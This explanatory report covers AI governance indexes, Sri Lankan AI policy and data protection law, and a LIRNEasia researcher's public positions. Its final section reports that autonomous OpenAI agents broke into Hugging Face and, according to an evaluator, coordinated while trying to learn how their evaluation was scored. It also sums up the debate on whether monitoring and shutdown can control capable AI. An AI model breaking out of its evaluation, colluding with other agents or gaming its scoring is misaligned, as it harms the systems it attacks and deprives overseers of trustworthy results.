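The 2026 edition has 38 indicators. Thirty-seven belong to five equally weighted dimensions, and the other, for government misuse of AI, can reduce the final score. Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60%, civil society engagement for 10% and "enabling conditions" for 30%. The enabling conditions are outside ratings and statistics, which replaced the first edition's coefficients.

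This example applies Adeleke and colleagues' scoring rules to an imaginary country. It starts with human oversight of AI, one of four policy indicators in the "Ethics and Sustainability" dimension.

1. The researcher finds one guideline on human oversight that applies to both government and companies. A guideline earns 7 points. This one covers all sectors, which adds 1 point, and deals with half of the required subjects, which adds 0.5. The total is 8.5 out of a possible 16.
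2. The government also runs one programme on the subject. Each programme adds 2 points, up to a limit of 6, so the indicator has 10.5 points out of 22. If 22 points corresponds to 100, that is a score of about 48.
3. The other three policy indicators in the dimension score 0, 12 and 40. The average of the four is 25.
4. Civil society engagement scores 40 and enabling conditions score 60. The dimension score is 0.6 × 25 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 60, or 37.
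5. The other dimensions score 30, 32, 35 and 41, which makes the average of all five 35.
6. The researcher finds one documented case in which the government used AI in a way the index considers an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. This cuts the score by 4%, to 33.6. Four or more cases would cut it by 10%, the maximum.

In the fourth step, enabling conditions contribute 18 points and AI policy only 15, even though policy has twice the weight. A country with the same ratings in every dimension but no AI policies or civil society work would still score 18. Under the first edition's method, it would have scored zero, because a coefficient has nothing to adjust without evidence.

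The rules also give formal adoption a lot of weight. Sri Lanka's national AI strategy was still a draft in early 2026 (Mohanty, *AI Governance in South Asia*, 2026). A draft can earn at most 3 of the 16 framework points on any indicator, while a guideline with the same content could earn 9 once the government adopted it. That may be a fair reward for commitment, but adoption alone doesn't provide the staff or money to carry out the policy.

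### What the scores can show

The index is most useful as a record of which rules and programmes exist. For example, a Sri Lankan official drafting procurement rules could use it to see which other Asian governments have them. It is less useful for judging whether people are better protected. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, describes the first edition as measuring stated commitments and policies rather than how countries deploy AI.

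Adeleke and colleagues largely accept this, stating that the index doesn't directly assess whether policies work or how AI affects people's rights. They responded by collecting more evidence of implementation. The new edition records up to three government initiatives for each framework, where the first edition recorded one action per theme. It also records whether a framework has a budget, a responsible body and a monitoring plan. This is an improvement, but the initiatives score only counts initiatives, so a short training course can earn as many points as a new oversight body.

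Some of the scoring rules have odd effects. If a researcher records two frameworks on a topic, the index averages their scores. A country with a law worth 14 points that adds a guideline worth 8 would drop to 11, provided the law already applied to both government and companies. The makers average the scores because they assume the frameworks complement each other, but that seems a better reason to add points than to deduct them. Where the same type of document can be either binding or non-binding, the binding version earns only one more point, although the 2026 report treats the lack of binding rules as a major problem.

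Researchers are also limited to public evidence. Puerta Pereira describes the data as self-reported, which is a little unfair because local researchers collect the evidence and others review it. Many of the documents do come from governments, though, so a government that publishes everything will look more active than one that does the same work without publicising it. Countries where journalists and campaigners can work freely probably look worse on misuse of AI, because it is more likely to be exposed there. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found documented misuse in 35 countries, which is best read as a minimum.

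The outside ratings are harder to defend in their present form. Including the rule of law makes sense, since an AI law does little if courts don't enforce it. But the enabling conditions also include the share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources. This is one of two enabling conditions in its dimension, so it can add up to 3 points to the final score (0.3 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 3%). That is as much as a country can gain from everything its government does about human oversight of AI (0.6 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 3%).

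The makers reply that AI governance depends on wider social and institutional conditions as well as policy, and that giving the ratings their own pillar makes the results easier to interpret. The separate pillar does help, because anyone who distrusts the ratings can now set it aside and look at AI policy alone, which was harder when a coefficient affected every score. An independent statistical review found the index robust overall, though other reasonable choices would change some scores and ranks. That finding supports the arithmetic, but it can't show that the indicators capture what matters. Small differences in rank, such as the one between Singapore and China, probably don't mean much.

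### The Asia AI4D Observatory

LIRNEasia's next regional project, the Asia AI4D Observatory, may fill some of these gaps. The three-year project on responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia began in February 2026. LIRNEasia (2026) says it leads the observatory with the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, which also funded the second edition of the index, pay for it.

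The partners plan to track countries' progress and map what each has to work with, including data, computing power, skills, investment and regulation. They will also build a collection of real uses of AI in the region. This could be the most valuable part, because the index covers what governments promise and do, but not individual AI systems. If the collection includes failures as well as successes, researchers could compare a country's rules with what happens when a hospital or ministry uses AI.

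Other plans include training, advice to governments and work on the priorities of women, people with disabilities and Indigenous communities. By July 2026 LIRNEasia had begun its mapping studies and a review of existing AI indexes. Most of the work with governments is due in the second and third years. LIRNEasia's announcement doesn't name any staff, so Chandana's role in the observatory isn't known.

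### A paper on South Asia

Chandana was one of four experts who reviewed a draft of Mohanty's paper, which the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, published in February 2026. The arguments are Mohanty's, and the paper doesn't record what Chandana said about the draft.

Mohanty compares India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan, and argues that they are similar enough to work together. All five have published a national AI strategy, at least in draft, and none has passed a separate AI law. They are adapting existing laws and using soft law instead, an approach Chandana also favours for Sri Lanka. All five also want to depend less on foreign suppliers and to have AI that works in local languages. Mohanty recommends that they pool language data, share computing power and set up "data corridors" for specific purposes such as forecasting floods or tracking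 disease.

The evidence for this convergence comes largely from strategy documents, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the index. Governments can use similar language about inclusion and trust while having very different resources. India's national AI programme started with a budget of about 1.2 billion US dollars, while Sri Lanka set aside about 5 million for its own in 2024. India is much larger, but a shared computing system would still depend heavily on Indian money and equipment, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller countries' wish for self-reliance. The data corridors look more practical, because two neighbours could start exchanging river levels for flood warnings without matching India's budget or first agreeing on how to regulate AI in general.

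## Public positions on governing AI in Sri Lanka

Chandana bases his advice to the Sri Lankan government on its limited capacity. In talks and interviews since 2024, he has recommended choosing small AI projects over large ones and using existing laws rather than passing a new AI law. Most of his talks are recorded mainly in LIRNEasia's own summaries, but he explains his argument at length in his own words in a December 2025 newspaper interview.

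### Starting with small projects

At the AI Asia Summit in Colombo in 2024, Chandana advised the public sector against large AI projects that would be hard to maintain. According to LIRNEasia's *Adopting AI in Sri Lanka's public sector with vision & caution* (2024), he recommended starting small projects that officials could learn from and documenting each phase to guide later policy. He noted that the government's pilots often began with good data and decision-makers who knew their field well. He also urged officials to build on the draft national AI strategy instead of duplicating it.

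Small projects limit the damage from mistakes. If a program that screens welfare applications wrongly refuses 1% of them, a trial with 500 applicants produces five wrong refusals, which staff can correct by hand. Among two million applicants, the same program would wrongly refuse 20,000. But a small trial can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one applicant in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of showing up among 500 people, yet it would affect about 200 of the two million. Officials would therefore have to keep checking for errors as a project grew.

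On 7 December 2024, Chandana moderated a panel at LIRNEasia's forum on data for AI and asked the speakers what they had learned from trying to use data. Amarasinghe replied that these systems depend on the people who use them, so the public sector needs staff with the skills to use and buy them, according to Daily Mirror's *LIRNEasia hosts Exclusive Forum in Colombo*. Yasith Fernando of Dialog Finance argued that a country must be driven by data before it can be driven by AI. The panel also discussed using electronic health records to improve disease screening, and Daily FT reported that speakers thought existing data protection principles could accommodate this.

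Chandana made a similar argument at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Taipei, in February 2025. He argued that regulation alone can't ensure responsible AI, and called for training, education and public awareness as well, according to LIRNEasia (2025). Another reason to start small, he said, is that early projects show policymakers where regulation has gaps. LIRNEasia's *AI Governance Archives* list no later talk by him outside Sri Lanka.

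### Existing laws first, then soft law

Chandana gave the fullest account of his position in *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*, an interview by Munasinghe (2025) for The Sunday Morning. He said AI was already a concern for Sri Lanka because businesses in health, retail, transport and finance were using it. But he thought the state lacked the capacity for a comprehensive AI law. Even the European Union had to revise its plans for the AI Act after the rise of generative AI, and was still struggling to implement the act.

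He therefore proposed that regulators apply the laws they already have and use soft law to explain how these cover AI. Regulators would then learn from experience where the real gaps were. The Constitution guarantees equality, and the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) covers some decisions made solely by automated means. Officials could interpret the Right to Information Act, or Parliament could amend it, to require agencies to disclose their use of AI. The Consumer Affairs Authority could treat unexplained price discrimination by an algorithm as an unfair trade practice.

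The pricing example also shows a weakness of this approach. If a shopping app quotes one customer 4,000 rupees for a fan and another 5,000, neither sees the other's price, so neither has a reason to complain. The authority would have to look for such cases itself, for example by using test accounts.

Chandana suggested a public register of government AI systems, like the UK's, that would list each system's purpose, the data it uses and whom it may affect. He thought that when a system influences a decision about someone's credit or welfare, that person should be told which data and factors mattered and how to challenge the result. He considered this more useful than publishing source code. He also favoured independent audits, with published summaries that leave out sensitive technical details.

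He preferred existing institutions to new ones for overseeing AI. He suggested that the government could widen the remit of a regulator that already deals with data, or create an advisory council without statutory powers, perhaps inside GovTech or a ministry. But he warned against overloading a regulator that was still becoming established. The Data Protection Authority fits that description, since it was still setting up its secretariat in 2026.

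GovTech seems a poor place for such a council. ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) describes GovTech as the government's agency for carrying out digital projects, and a planned Digital Economy Authority as the body that will set policy. A council inside GovTech might have to criticise GovTech's own systems. LIRNEasia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026) reports that Chandana wanted "enforceable oversight mechanisms", which an advisory council could not provide by itself.

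Chandana drew his positive examples from India and Singapore. India considered a dedicated AI law before turning to guidelines, supported by a data protection law and an AI Safety Institute. Singapore has a model governance framework, an open-source testing tool called AI Verify, and sandboxes in which companies try out new technology under government supervision. However, both countries have capacity that Sri Lanka lacks. Chandana credited India's central government with strong technical and policy talent, and Singapore's data protection agency with significant expertise. The two countries' experience suggests that soft law can work under a capable regulator, but it doesn't show whether soft law suits a weak one. Chandana acknowledged part of this problem, saying that Sri Lanka should start with what it can realistically manage.

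### When an algorithm refuses a loan

The PDPA matters most to this argument. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan without any employee looking at her application. Under section 18 of the *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022*, she, or someone she authorises in writing, could ask the bank to review the decision. The *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* gives the bank a month to respond, or up to three months with an extension, and normally prevents it from charging a fee.

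She would first have to show that the refusal had, or was likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on her legal rights and freedoms. A bank could reply that she is free to apply elsewhere or try again next year. In the interview, Chandana described the test as "significant effects", which would be much easier to meet. The applicant would have a better case if the program had discriminated against her, because the 2025 amendment extended section 18 to constitutional rights, including equality.

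Even then, she has no right to a review if another law authorises the automated decision, if the Data Protection Authority has authorised it, if she consented to it, or if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with her. The contract exemption does not apply to special categories of personal data.

A bank could try to rely on the contract exemption, but automation hardly seems "necessary" when a loan officer could make the same decision. Consent may be a bigger obstacle for the applicant, because the bank could ask for it on the application form. The EU's data protection law has similar exemptions, but it still guarantees the right to have a person intervene. In Sri Lanka, an applicant in an exempt case would have only the safeguards that the Authority chose to put in its rules.

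If the bank refused to review its decision, she could appeal to the Authority, and then to the Court of Appeal within 30 days of the Authority's decision. The Authority would decide whether the bank had lawfully refused the review, not whether she should get the loan. If the bank reviewed the case and turned her down again, she could not appeal the second decision under section 19. Section 18 also does not require a human to do the review.

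She can't use any of these rights yet. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) brings sections 2 and 3 and Parts I and III of the act into force on 1 January 2027. Sections 18 and 19 are in Part II, which has no starting date. The Data Protection Authority's *Personal Data Protection Circular* (2026) confirms that the Authority will hear appeals only once the relevant provisions are in force.

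From January, a refused borrower will have some indirect protection. The bank will have to keep her data accurate and up to date, and assess the risks before it begins profiling its customers extensively. But *Data Protection in Transition* (2026), by the law firm Neelakandan, points out that the order also leaves out Part VII, which provides for penalties of up to 10 million rupees. Chandana told The Sunday Morning that the PDPA anchors AI governance in "enforceable rights". For a refused borrower, that claim was premature in December 2025 and still is a year later.

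### The case for a binding AI law

The loan case gives critics of soft law a good argument. A binding AI law could require the bank to tell applicants that a program made the decision, keep auditable records, and offer a human review regardless of what the application form said, while guidelines can only recommend these steps. A voluntary register has the same problem, because agencies with the worst systems have the least reason to list them.

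Existing laws also tend to apply after harm has occurred, and often only if the victim complains. This may be tolerable for an unfair price, since a court can order a refund, but much less so for a rare disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. A speaker at a February 2026 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Inclusion Innovation & the Future of AI* (2026), shared Chandana's preference for existing law but thought governments should act in advance on unlikely, high-impact risks of this kind.

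Chandana replied in the interview that technology often outpaces a government's ability to update and implement AI laws, and that rigid rules may be obsolete by the time they take effect. But he also said that sensible rules build the trust businesses need, and that problems come from confusing rules or expensive audits for low-risk uses.

This argument is strong against copying the EU's act, which requires a large staff of specialists to enforce, but weaker against a short law with a few clear duties. A ministry needs little technical skill to publish a list of its AI systems, and Parliament could make this a binding duty by amending the Right to Information Act, as Chandana's own suggestion would allow. Chandana accepted that applying existing laws to AI would also require training for judges, lawyers and regulators.

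The second edition of the Global Index found that governments often fail to implement the frameworks they adopt, whether these are binding laws or guidelines. The PDPA's main duties will begin nearly five years after Parliament passed it. Chandana would expect such a delay for an ambitious law in a state with few regulators, but it also counts against his plan, because Sri Lanka can't yet rely on the law most useful to it.

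### Where the strategy and laws stand in late 2026

At the end of the December 2025 interview, Chandana named three priorities: an official AI strategy, a coordination committee whose members had enough time for the work, and a short set of ethical principles. The strategy's status is still unclear. The Government of Sri Lanka released *AI Sri Lanka 2028* as a draft for public consultation in July 2024, and Chandana was still waiting for the current government's version when he spoke. Yet according to a November 2026 Daily FT column, *Time for AI to make inroads in Sri Lanka*, the Cabinet approved the strategy in August 2024. Both accounts could be true, because Sri Lanka elected a new president that September, and the new government may have decided to revise the approved strategy.

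The original PDPA required most of its provisions to start within 36 months, but the 2025 amendment removed that deadline and lets the minister choose any date. Fernando (2026) reported in *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027* that the Ministry of Digital Economy planned to begin enforcement within a year from January 2027. Under this plan, the right to a review could still be many months away.

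The cybersecurity bill, which Chandana expected to add "another layer of protection", is not yet law. Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Moves Closer to Long-Awaited Cybersecurity Legislation After Years of Stalling* (2026) reported in November that the government was finalising it. The site expects the bill to create a cybersecurity authority and require organisations in key sectors to report incidents, but it names no source, so these details are provisional.

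Another bill may matter more for AI. In June 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a digital economy law that would create institutions with regulatory and enforcement powers, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026). The law will also deal with AI, so depending on its text, Sri Lanka could get binding AI rules without a separate AI act.

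The government has made international commitments that are closer to soft law. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka Reaffirms Commitment to Responsible AI*, it joined the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and the president proposed there that countries in the region cooperate on language datasets and tools for evaluating AI.

### The Hugging Face break-in and "normal technology"

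Chandana returned to these questions on the Sri Lankan broadcaster NewsFirst on 9 August 2026, the month after autonomous AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ameresekere (2026), in *LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Merl Chandana at NewsFirst*, reports that Chandana discussed the threat such systems pose to countries like Sri Lanka, which has developing digital infrastructure and few regulators. He recommended reviewing and amending existing cybersecurity laws instead of introducing new ones, and updating school curricula to teach digital literacy.

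Chandana also warned against treating AI as a fully independent actor, because this draws attention away from the people who make decisions about it. Citing researchers at Princeton University, he urged the public to think of AI as "normal technology". The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put electricity and the internet in the same class, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

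Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them and from the slower process of organisations changing to use those products. A hospital, for example, may need years to test a diagnostic system, train its staff and settle who is liable for errors. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, which gives societies time to adapt. They also argue that people can control capable AI that isn't perfectly trustworthy by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They would rather governments invest in resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks, than try to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations.

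Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is already spreading faster than this account allows, partly because workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise. They also expect AI to speed up AI research and become much more capable than people, at which point ordinary methods of control might fail. The main disagreement is over whether institutions will have time to notice and correct mistakes. Chandana's preference for learning from experience depends on their having that time.

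The Hugging Face case doesn't fit his view well, because the OpenAI model doesn't seem to have been following an outsider's instructions. Ameresekere writes that the model "was manipulated" into the attacks, though this may not be Chandana's own wording. But METR, an independent evaluator, found in its August 2026 investigation that many agents had coordinated and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

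Chandana's claim that humans remain responsible still holds. People at OpenAI built the agents, decided to run the evaluation and chose the safeguards, so they are responsible even for behaviour they didn't want. But his claim that human intentions shape what AI does needs qualifying, because people can set a goal without foreseeing or wanting the way an agent pursues it. The case also makes it harder to accept his view, as Ameresekere summarises it, that AI helps people in "predictable ways".

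This matters for the law he wants to amend because hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access, and in a case like this there may be no such person. Parliament could require anyone who runs agents to isolate them properly, keep logs and report break-ins, regardless of intent. The unfinished cybersecurity bill would be an obvious place for these duties, although it is a new law. Sri Lanka would have little power over a laboratory in California, but it could apply the rules to local companies that run agents, and require a Colombo bank or hospital to report an attack by someone else's agents.
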